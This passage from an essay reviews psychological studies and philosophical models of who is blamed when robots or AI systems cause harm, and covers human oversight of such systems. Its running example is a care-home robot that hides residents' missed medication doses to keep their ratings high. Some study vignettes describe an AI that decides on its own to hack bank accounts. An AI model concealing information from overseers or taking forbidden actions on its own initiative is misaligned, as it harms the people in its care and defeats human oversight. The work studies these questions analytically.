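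## Whom do people actually blame?

After the resident's stroke, her family, the care home's staff and the local newspaper will probably blame someone, whether or not philosophers think anyone deserves it. Psychologists usually study blame by describing an accident in a few sentences and asking readers how much they blame the machine, the people around it and the circumstances. The results seem to conflict. In some experiments people blame a robot more when it is more autonomous, and in others they blame a person more when her partner is a machine.

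### Robots that seem to act for themselves

*Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) was an early study of how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect whom people hold responsible. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) reports that research mostly suggests people hold a robot more responsible if they think it is more autonomous. But it also cites an experiment in which people gave more responsibility to partners who seemed to have less agency.

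North Carolina State University's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* describes a study in which the university's psychologists Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan asked 164 people to read about workplace accidents and divide the blame among a human, a robot and the environment. Participants gave a non-autonomous robot almost as little blame as the environment, and an autonomous robot almost as much as the human. The university summarizes this as people usually blaming the robot if it was autonomous, but according to the researchers' abstract, the human still received slightly more blame.

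In the stories about autonomous robots, the human monitored the robot rather than operating it. Readers may have blamed her less for that reason, whatever they thought of the robot.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, avoided this problem by changing only the machine's name. They wrote 24 short accident reports, and each of their 145 participants read eight. In one, a machine was moving a metal rod along a production line when the rod impaled a car worker's shoulder. Some participants read that the machine was an "autonomous fabrication robot" and others that it was a "fabrication machine". On average, participants blamed robots 0.29 points more than machines on a seven-point scale, and the difference was 0.35 in a second study with 143 people. Participants also thought the robots had more agency, such as self-control, but not more feelings. The difference in perceived agency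 statistically accounted for about half of the extra blame in the first study.

The effect is small, and the score combines causal responsibility with blame. One of the three questions was whether the machine had caused the accident, and a person could say yes without thinking that it deserved blame. The more useful result may be that people blamed the manager in charge of safety equally whether the accident involved a robot or a machine. If the care home called its robot autonomous to protect its manager, it might increase the blame on the robot without reducing the blame on the manager.

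People also blame robots they have met. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Robovie miscounted the items participants found in a scavenger hunt and denied them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. Afterwards, 65% said it was at least partly to blame. That figure includes anyone who assigned the robot even a little blame, but these participants had lost something, unlike the readers of a short story.

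### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

Many machines share control with a person who is supposed to catch their errors. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) studied this arrangement using stories about a car with a main driver and a second driver who watches and can override the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and a pedestrian died in every crash. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

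In some stories the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the second driver far more than the main driver, by about 64 points in the first study, and whether the second driver was a human or a machine made little difference. In other stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to swerve, so both had made a mistake. People blamed the human more than the machine for this in all five studies, but the size of the gap varied widely.

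| Study | Participants | Stories | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Crashes, including some cars with two human or two machine drivers | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Crashes in cars shared by a human and a machine | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Crashes in realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Similar articles, shown to a representative US sample | 2.6 |

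Study 5 is the best guide to public opinion. Its participants blamed both drivers heavily, giving the machine about 66 points and the human less than 3 points more. People seem to blame the human more, but perhaps not enough to matter much in practice.

People also blamed the machine less when a human was on board. In Study 2, they gave a fully automated car 75.6 points of blame for failing to swerve. They gave the machine 59.5 when it drove and a human monitored it, and 48.5 when it monitored a human driver, although it failed to avoid the pedestrian each time.

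Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore blame carmakers too little. A gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for that, although in a 2025 case about a fatal crash on Autopilot, a Florida jury did assign two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla.

Other vehicle studies differ on who gets more blame. Dawtry and Callan describe two (Li et al., 2016; Pöllänen et al., 2020) in which people blamed an autonomous car more than an ordinary car, but less than a human driver. In Li's study, autonomy mainly increased the blame for the manufacturer and the government. By contrast, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites studies from 2021 and 2025 in which people blamed the humans less than the automated systems.

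How the human and the machine work together may explain some of this. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) used stories about driving, medicine and warfare in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Across three studies with 628 people, participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, with no detectable difference between human and machine. In the third study, blaming one more led people to blame the other less. When a human and a machine share a single task, as in the car with two drivers, people may try harder to work out who was in charge.

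### Sharing an office with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a more consistent shift of responsibility towards the human. Participants read about a two-member team that processes loan applications at a bank. The team paired a human employee with an AI system for some participants and with a second employee for others. In each story, an investigation finds that the team has made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing indicates which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the human employee).

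| Study | Participants | Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | The participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in total | An employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | | An employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | The participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4, observing | 601 in total | An employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4, taking part | | The participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

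People assigned the human a share of the responsibility that was 7 to 13 points higher when the teammate was an AI rather than another human. (The paper's overview lists the largest gap as 14 points, but the detailed results give 13.) They did this even when judging themselves, although nothing in the story suggested that they had done anything wrong. In the first study, though, people still gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility with an AI teammate, and even less with a human one.

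Nyilasy and colleagues think people shift responsibility to the human because they see an AI as less free to choose. In the second study, participants also used a slider to divide autonomy between the two teammates. They gave the employee about 70 points when the teammate was an AI and 53 when it was another employee. Statistically, this difference accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point gap in responsibility, so more than half of the effect needs another explanation. Feeling that the AI threatened their self-worth did not explain it. Participants also thought an AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but that did not explain how they divided responsibility.

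Perceived autonomy is a plausible cause, but these studies measured it without varying it. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, and may have adjusted those ratings to fit whom they had held responsible. The stories were also about office software, not robots. A robot that comes into a resident's room and talks to her may seem more autonomous than a loan program. If so, people would probably assign less of this extra responsibility to the nurse who works with it.

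### Who chose to rob the bank?

Carro and Lagnado varied autonomy in their experiments. In every story, a human or an AI hacks into bank accounts and someone loses money, but the stories differ in who decided to hack them. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily. The first three rows below come from a study of about 160 people, and the last two from a study of another 160 or so.

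| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack banks, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The human asks the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides by itself to get money and to hack banks for it | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the human to hack banks, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks the human to make money, and the human chooses to hack banks | 94 | 25 |

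When only one party chose to hack, people put most of the blame on that party. An AI that chose hacking as its method got no more blame if it also had the autonomy to choose its own goal.

People still judged humans more harshly for the same act. They gave a human 94 points and an AI 74 for choosing to hack, and 87 and 47 for following an order to hack. Participants may have doubted that an AI, unlike a person, could refuse a criminal order. Likewise, if the care-home robot hid the missed dose only because the resident told it to, people might hold her mostly responsible. They would probably blame the robot more if hiding the dose had been its own idea.

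In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the stories. In the story where a user orders the AI to hack banks, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack them, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave the developer 78 points of blame and the AI 49. Adding the developer lowered people's ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

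The last study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the story where the user only asks for money, the blame she received fell from 50 points to 28, although her request was just as innocent. Many current robots use one model to plan and another to move, so a supplier who explained this to a resident's family might unintentionally shift blame away from the staff. Some of the drop could be due to differences between the participants, since the two versions went to separate groups with average ages of about 38 and 45.

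### Sparrow's war crime in three countries

Sparrow thought that people would be reluctant to hold a machine morally responsible for a death. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with his example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. They analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read that a general sent an aircraft to attack a metal factory and that its pilot bombed the soldiers. Some were told that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI. All participants then rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible each party was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

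Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong in the AI and human-pilot versions. They held the AI less morally responsible than the human pilot, by 0.6 standard deviations in the United States, 0.8 in Japan and 1.2 in Germany. But their average responsibility rating for the AI was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan, which suggests that few of them found the idea of a responsible machine absurd.

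Participants also held the general more responsible if he had sent an AI, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The average rating for the pilot and the general did not differ significantly between the human and AI versions. People seem to have moved some of the responsibility from the pilot to the general, while keeping the total about the same. They still held a general who sent an AI less responsible than a human pilot. In the care home, people might similarly blame the manager more for a robot's silence than for a nurse's, but less than they would have blamed the nurse.

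Kneer and Christen see these results as support for Danaher's claim that people will look for someone to punish when a robot does harm. The support is indirect because they asked about responsibility, not punishment. They also didn't let participants hold the programmer or the manufacturer responsible, so some of the responsibility assigned to EMEX2 may have been meant for its makers. Answers differed little between the three countries, but all three are rich democracies, and people elsewhere may judge differently.

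### Stereotypes about who should clean up

Blame may also depend on whom people expect to put things right after a robot's mistake. Stedtler and Leventi argue that robots that resemble a particular social group, such as assistants with female voices, can reinforce stereotypes about that group. If people come to expect women to put a robot's mistakes right, they may blame women more than men for failing to do so.

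This is a philosophical argument, and most of the experiments it draws on measured what people liked, not whom they blamed. In one, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable orders, but not female robots that did the same. In another, men preferred apologetic voice assistants to sound female, and interrupted assistants more often than women did. The worry is reasonable in a care home, where a family might expect a female nurse, more than a male one, to have noticed the missed tablet. To test it, researchers would need to vary the nurse's gender as well as the robot's, and ask participants whom they blame.

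### How both results can be true

Much of the conflict disappears because the experiments compared different things. The NC State study compared an autonomous robot to a simpler one. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person working with an AI to a person working with another human. Suppose people judging an accident would give any nurse 70 points of blame, an autonomous robot 60 and a simple robot 20.

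| The nurse's partner | Partner's blame | Nurse's blame | Nurse's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | 20 | 70 | 78% |
| Autonomous robot | 60 | 70 | 54% |
| Another nurse | 70 | 70 | 50% |

These people blame the autonomous robot three times as much as the simple one and almost as much as the nurse. They also give the nurse a larger share of the blame when her partner is a robot of either kind than when it is another nurse. Autonomy therefore shifts blame to the robot, but the nurse still takes more of it than she would if she worked with another person.

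The numbers are invented, but perceived autonomy could produce this pattern. People blame a robot more if they think it could have acted differently, and most still seem to think that a human has more freedom than a machine. Blame also depends on how the story describes the AI's role. Carro and Lagnado specified exactly what the AI had chosen, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues left this open, and their participants seem to have assumed that an AI at work mostly follows instructions. So a family may blame the robot if they hear that "the robot decided to keep it secret", but the nurse if they hear that "the nurse did the round with an AI system".

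### Does the person who gets the blame deserve it?

These experiments can show that a philosopher is wrong about what people think, as Sparrow seems to have been. Using them to show who is really to blame is harder, partly because participants may mean different things by "blame". Awad and colleagues point out that people can say a forest fire is to blame for driving residents from their homes without wanting to punish it. They also found that people blamed a car and its manufacturer about equally, so someone who blames the car may really be condemning the company.

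People may also blame a robot because they misunderstand how it works. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) proposes that people blame AI systems because they think the systems can have guilty states of mind, such as knowingly taking a risk. If the care-home robot can't know anything in that sense, people who blame it for ignoring the danger of a stroke are mistaken about the facts, however many people blame it.

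Some influences on blame are hard to defend. Calling a machine an "autonomous robot" doesn't change what it did to the worker's shoulder. Describing an AI's parts separately lowered the user's blame for an innocent request from 50 points to 28, but it doesn't change how much blame she deserves. At least one of those ratings must be wrong, and the experiment can't show which.

Philosophers rely on intuitions about blame, so these findings matter to them. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories allow and how much "robust intuitions" call for. By that definition, anyone claiming a gap needs evidence that the intuitions are robust. The agreement among Americans, Japanese and Germans is some evidence of robustness, but the effects of labels and descriptions are evidence against it.

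How much weight intuitions should get depends partly on what responsibility is. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the debate to an older disagreement about reactive attitudes, feelings such as resentment and gratitude towards people for how they act. The philosopher P. F. Strawson made these attitudes central to responsibility in 1962. If people do resent robots, a follower of Strawson has reason to care, while Matthias, who thinks responsibility requires control, could dismiss the resentment as a widespread error. Stedtler and Leventi add that resentment often reflects power and social convention instead of morality, so even Strawson's followers need to ask whose resentment they are counting.

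The wish to punish someone is especially doubtful evidence. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, adapts an argument by the philosopher Isaac Wiegman, which runs roughly like this:

1. Anger makes people feel that wrongdoers deserve punishment, whatever good or harm the punishment does.
2. Humans evolved this feeling because punishing others had useful consequences, such as deterring them.
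3. So people would have the feeling whether or not anyone truly deserved to be punished.
4. So the feeling is not evidence that anyone does.

Kraaijeveld accepts that another argument could justify retribution, but thinks that until people have such an argument, they should learn to control the urge, much as they should control an unconscious prejudice. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at other self-driving vehicles and slashed their tyres, but this did not punish anyone responsible for her death.

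The argument may prove too much, since evolution presumably also shaped people's feeling that suffering is bad, and few would stop trusting that feeling for this reason. But it is enough here to draw the weaker conclusion that a strong urge to blame someone doesn't by itself show that the person is at fault. If a survey found that nine in ten people would blame the nurse for the resident's stroke, the care home would have good reason to expect her to become a scapegoat. To judge whether she was at fault, it would still need to find out whether she knew that the robot kept some information secret.

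## Does a human supervisor remain responsible?

Suppose the care home responds to the resident's stroke by making the nurse the robot's supervisor. The robot still chooses what to do about a missed dose, but its choices now appear on her screen, and the rota lists her as the person in charge. If another resident comes to harm, that resident's family will know whom to ask. Whether the nurse can fairly be held responsible depends on what the screen shows her and whether she can change what the robot does.

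### In the loop or on the loop

Engineers describe a supervisor as "in the loop" if the robot acts only after she approves, as at Level 5 of the ten-level scale. She is "on the loop" if the robot acts unless she stops it in time, as at Level 6. In both cases she sees what residents have confided, so the home would have to warn them.

Human supervision can work well when the supervisor has information the robot lacks. Suppose the robot proposes to report that a resident missed her tablets, but the nurse knows the resident took them at dinner with her daughter. The nurse can correct the mistake with one tap. Her approval is worth much less if she sees only the robot's one-line summary and has ten seconds to respond.

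*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* criticizes the military practice of simply putting an operator "in the kill chain", because operators often have too little information and time, and the way a system presents its findings can bias them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that some systems work at a pace and scale that no person can supervise. A nurse also tends to stop looking at a screen that is nearly always right.

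### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe what a supervisor needs besides being in the loop. People in the debate over autonomous weapons were already calling for "meaningful human control", but policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based theirs on guidance control, an idea from the philosophy of free will. Roughly, a person has guidance control over an action if it comes from her own way of deciding and that way responds to reasons.

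Their account has two conditions, which *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study with physicians, quotes:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances".
- **Tracing:** its actions must be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" in at least one person who designs or uses it.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain tracking as a test of whether the robot would act differently if the reason changed. The nurse wants to hear about missed doses because some are dangerous. A robot tracks her reason if it reports a missed blood thinner but would not have reported a missed vitamin. The robot that learned to please residents fails the test because it reports neither. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*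 treats tracking as a matter of degree, so a robot that reports missed blood thinners but overlooks missed insulin would be partly under human control.

A robot can also track immediate reasons well but miss broader ones. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but doesn't account for its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

Requiring a robot to track human reasons doesn't settle whose reasons count. The resident's reason is her privacy and the nurse's is her patient's health, and in the blood thinner case the robot can't act on both. Someone has to decide which reason should take priority before anyone can test whether the robot tracks it.

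The nurse did not meet the tracing condition before the stroke because nobody had told her that the robot kept secrets. The engineer knew how the robot learned but may not have known what a missed blood thinner can do, while the manager may have known the medical risk but not how the robot learned. If so, none of the people involved had the necessary understanding. A short training session might fix this if the nurse could also change the robot's settings.

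Neither condition requires a person to approve each of the robot's choices. If the nurse understands the robot and it reliably acts on the right reasons, it can be under meaningful human control even while she is asleep. Approving every choice may not give her that control, for example if she taps "approve" two hundred times a night.

### Calculating a supervisor's share

These conditions don't tell the home how much the nurse contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to calculate it. They measure causal responsibility, and ask how uncertain the human's decision remains to someone who already knows what the machine recommended. If X is the human's decision and Y is the machine's recommendation, then

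responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X).

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a decision X with possible outcomes x, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. H(X, Y) is the combined uncertainty about the decision and the recommendation Y, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known. The result ranges from 0, when the recommendation completely determines the decision, to 1, when the two are unrelated.

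Suppose the robot checks 100 doses and flags 20 as missed, and a nurse decides which residents to visit. One nurse always follows the robot's flags. Another also uses what she has seen, so she skips five flagged residents who took their tablets at dinner and visits five others whose tablets she found on the floor.

| | Always follows: visits | Always follows: no visit | Uses own information: visits | Uses own information: no visit |
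|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot flags the dose | 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Robot doesn't flag it | 0 | 80 | 5 | 75 |

The robot flags 20% of doses in both cases, so H(Y) = 0.722 bits. Both nurses visit 20 residents, so H(X) is also 0.722. The joint entropy H(X, Y) is 0.722 for the nurse who always follows the robot and 1.154 for the other.

- Always follows: (0.722 − 0.722) / 0.722 = 0
- Uses her own information: (1.154 − 0.722) / 0.722 = 0.60

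The second nurse scores 60%, although she disagrees with the robot about only 10 doses in 100. Most doses need no visit, so she and the robot would often agree even if they decided independently, and the formula excludes that agreement.

The formula gives higher scores for acting independently of the robot, whether or not that does any good. A nurse who ignored the robot and visited residents at random would score 100%. When the score comes from observing a nurse at work, a 0 may mean that she had nothing to add or that she didn't bother to look. She might deserve blame in the second case, so a measure of causal responsibility can't settle who is at fault.

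Douer and Meyer then calculate the responsibility score for an ideal supervisor, who knows exactly how accurate the machine is and makes the best use of it. They rate the supervisor and the machine by sensitivity, the ability to tell real cases from false ones. Her responsibility is below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice hers, and close to zero when it is three times hers. When the two are equally sensitive, her responsibility is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, since a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind.

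A human supervisor also takes on more responsibility if the machine was built with priorities very different from hers. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, her share of the responsibility can rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. A nurse might rightly overrule a very accurate robot if its makers cared much more about avoiding false alarms than she does.

This model ignores time, so it can give the same score to a supervisor in the loop and one on the loop. In a care home, time is much of the difference between the two. If a nurse is called away to a fall, the robot doesn't have her approval to act when she is in the loop, but it goes ahead without her when she is on the loop. The model also assumes that the human and the machine behave consistently, so the home would have to recalculate her share of responsibility as the robot learned.

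### What people do and what they feel

Real supervisors are not ideal, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares the calculated responsibility of an ideal supervisor with two figures for real people: the responsibility they took on, measured by applying the formula to their decisions, and how much they said they felt they had contributed.

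Sixty students played factory inspectors. They saw rectangles of different heights and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be taller. A machine helped by showing a red or green light. The researchers made the task harder for half the students. On their own, those students could expect to be right about 69% of the time, and the others about 87%. Each student worked with two machines, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87% of the time.

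| Students and machine | Calculated | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judges, weaker machine | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weaker judges, better machine | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Better judges, weaker machine | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Better judges, better machine | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The three figures mostly rise and fall together. The exception is the weaker judges with the better machine, who took on almost four times as much responsibility as they should have. They overestimated their own ability and did worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light. Telling supervisors to think for themselves can therefore make a system less safe if the machine is more accurate than they are.

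In a second experiment, 30 students who were worse at judging the items used two machines that were equally good at telling them apart. One machine was set to the students' own priorities, and with it they again took on too much responsibility, 43% against a calculated 12%. The other was set so strongly towards catching defects that about half of its red lights were false alarms. The students rightly relied on it less, and their measured responsibility was 85% against a calculated 73%.

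Across both experiments, Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the calculated and measured averages. The model therefore predicts which groups will take on more responsibility, but its estimates of how much they will take on can still be far off.

How responsible the students felt depended most on how good they thought the machine was, and less on what they had contributed. A nurse might feel less responsible just because the supplier has praised the robot to her. But the students were asked about contribution, such as whether they had relied more on the machine than on themselves, and their mistakes in judging rectangles hurt nobody. The results are therefore weak evidence of how guilty a nurse would feel after a patient's stroke.

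### The operator who obeyed the alarm

Other people may assign a supervisor much more responsibility than the formula implies. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines a dairy in Israel where an operator starts a cleaning cycle when an alert indicates that a milk tank is empty. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and if the operator acts on it, the detergent ruins the milk.

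A false alert costs the dairy about 5,040 shekels if the operator obeys it. If he climbs up to check a tank that is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels. Even when he suspects a false alert, there is a 99.8% chance that the tank is empty. Checking would therefore cost about 748 shekels on average, and obeying about 11. The best policy is always to obey, which makes his calculated responsibility zero.

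The researchers asked five people at the dairy about an operator who obeyed a false alert and lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control-room operator assigned him little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave answers similar to the supervisor's.

Five opinions are only anecdotal evidence, as Douer and colleagues acknowledge, and the critics had a point. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called him. The calculation gave the operator only two options, to obey or to climb up and look. A phone call would have taken very little effort, so the operator's zero is partly due to the researchers leaving that option out.

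### Supervising with one button

The dairy operator could at least have refused to start the cleaning. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how having a machine narrow their choices affects supervisors' sense of responsibility.

In one experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video, an alarm signalled a problem, such as bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six possible actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. It never removed the correct action, but in the last video every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

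Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash. Those with only one selectable action felt less responsible than each of the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood it less well. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly.

People with one action also made better and faster decisions, as expected, since the AI had left them only the right answer. Having two or four actions instead of six brought no detectable improvement. In this experiment, the AI improved decisions only when it also made people feel less responsible. Participants with one action could still have rejected it, but did so in only about 3% of decisions.

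Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening a supervisor's sense of responsibility, as long as she keeps a meaningful choice. They also warn against pseudo-choices, which look like control but can't change the outcome. Their results suggest that this danger is serious. No available action could have prevented the last crash in the experiment, but people with two useless options felt more responsible for it than people with one. A care home could probably make a nurse feel responsible for the robot by giving her a second button that did nothing useful.

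The participants weren't professional supervisors and the drone wasn't real. Faas and colleagues also asked only about the supervisor, the AI and its developer, so participants could not assign responsibility to the company that used the drone. The findings on the AI are also unclear, because the paper's summary reports that judgments of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, while the detailed results show a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

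### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can bear the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly shields the technology and the company behind it from blame.

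The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of whether a human supervisor remains responsible. On the evening of 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published the findings of its investigation in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but waited one second before acting because Uber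 wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. It warned Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking down. The investigators found that a television programme was streaming on her phone, though she said she was only listening to it. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had made inattention more likely by cutting the crew from two people to one and rarely checking the recordings that would have shown whether operators were watching the road. It had also made inattention more dangerous by switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

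The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona for overseeing the tests too lightly. But the board investigates accidents and can't punish anyone. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

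Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's description perfectly. She could see the road, she had a working brake, and she knew her job. By Douer and Meyer's standard she could contribute a lot, so it was reasonable to give her some of the blame. She would have fit the description better if she had been watching closely and had relied on a warning that came 0.2 seconds before the crash.

The punishment fits the idea much better, because only the operator got a criminal record. Uber had designed a job in which she had to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened, and it had recordings it could have used to check whether she did. If the care home puts one nurse in charge of a robot on a ward of thirty residents, it should expect her to miss something, and it shares the responsibility when she does.

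### Setting the rules in advance

A supervisor who can't watch everything could do more of her work before the robot starts. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. They discuss AI agents that take many small steps on their own, such as a program that answers a researcher's email. The researcher would save little work if she had to approve every message, but she would find out about mistakes too late if she only checked the monthly totals.

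The supervisor writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may not do, the values it should weigh when no rule applies, and when it must stop and ask her. After each period of work, she reads the records and revises the agenda.

The care-home version might let the robot keep quiet about vitamins, require it to report blood thinners, and tell it to call the nurse if it doesn't recognise a tablet. The nurse could then supervise without learning every secret.

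The reviews matter because some harms become visible only over time. In Baum and colleagues' example, the secretary has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. It may be fine for the care-home robot to keep quiet about one missed vitamin, but thirty in a row could mean the resident has stopped looking after herself.

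Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, extend his argument about the lorry driver to the person who writes the agenda, so she can owe an answer for a harm even if she did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, which nobody has when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that the nurse may have had no chance to prevent this particular stroke, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against strokes in general, including by writing the agenda.

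The reply works if the nurse really could take precautions. If the supplier's software ignored a clear rule about blood thinners, Baum and colleagues hold the supplier answerable. If the manager wrote the rules and the nurse only happened to be on duty, their argument implies that the manager is answerable rather than the nurse, who had no earlier chance to take precautions.

They acknowledge that an agenda can become paperwork that creates an illusion of control. They also think people should postpone using a high-risk system if nobody can yet supervise it in this way. They consider only cases in which one person supervises one or more agents, which is a larger limitation for the care home because the manager and the nurse would share the supervision.

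### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that once machines are autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals will work. They begin with four requirements:

1. People or machines can be responsible for a harm only if their actions affected it.
2. Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the harm, given what they did and knew.
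3. At least one of them must have more than a trivial share.
4. The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies when people and machines form a loop, in which each one's behaviour influences the next. The care-home robot and a resident form a loop of two, because it learns from her ratings and she changes what she tells it. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each machine an autonomy score, Λ, from 0 to 1. To calculate it, they multiply two measures, which are how often the machine acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If a loop contains several machines, they use the lowest score.

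They then argue that nobody in the loop, including the machines, can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. The rest is arithmetic. In a loop with n members, the shares can add up to at most n(1 − Λ). That is less than 1 whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/n,

so the fourth requirement fails. This threshold is the accountability horizon. For a loop of two it is 0.5, and for a loop of three it is about 0.67. If a robot in a loop of two scored 0.7, each member could carry at most 30% of the responsibility, and the remaining 40% would belong to nobody. Better records or audits would help only if they also reduced the robot's autonomy.

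The care home satisfies the assumption about loops as long as its robot keeps learning from people. The assumption wouldn't apply to a robot that only sent reports to the nurse and didn't adapt to her responses, however autonomous it was.

A score above the threshold is much less realistic. To reach 0.7, the robot would have to act outside what its supervisor would approve at least 70% of the time, and a care home would surely switch it off. Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example scores 0.175 against a threshold of 0.67, and their automated trading example scores 0.62. The trading system exceeded the threshold only after they artificially raised its autonomy. Their simulations of 3,000 random systems confirmed that the formulas behave as expected but involved no real machines.

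The theorem also assumes that people's habits stay fixed during the period it covers and that the feedback loop settles down. Both assumptions may fail if residents gradually learn to hide their tablets from a robot that is still learning.

Even where the assumptions hold, the second requirement is hard to accept. Suppose a driver knowingly takes a 5% risk of killing a child, and the child dies. Because the requirement ties responsibility to foresight, it limits her to 5% of the responsibility and leaves at least 95% unassigned, although no machine was involved and nobody else was at fault. The same requirement produces the missing responsibility in the theorem.

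The theorem also assigns no responsibility for these outcomes to anyone outside the loop, on the grounds that their actions don't affect the outcomes. In the care home, that would excuse the engineer who chose to reward the robot for high ratings and the manager who put it on the medicine round, although both plainly affected what happened.

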